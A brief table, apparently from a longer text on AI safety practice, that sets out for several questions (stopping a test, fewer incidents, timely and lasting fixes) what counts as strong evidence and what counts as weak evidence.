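| Will people stop a test when they should? | Staff paused a run because of a weak signal | A policy that allows them to |
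| Have incidents become rarer? | The same search finds fewer cases per run, after allowing for late discoveries | Few incidents in the news |
| Did the fix arrive in time? | It was working before a stronger system first ran | It was ready before the stronger system's release |
| Will the fix last? | It has an owner, a budget and a stated condition for relaxing it | It is in force today |
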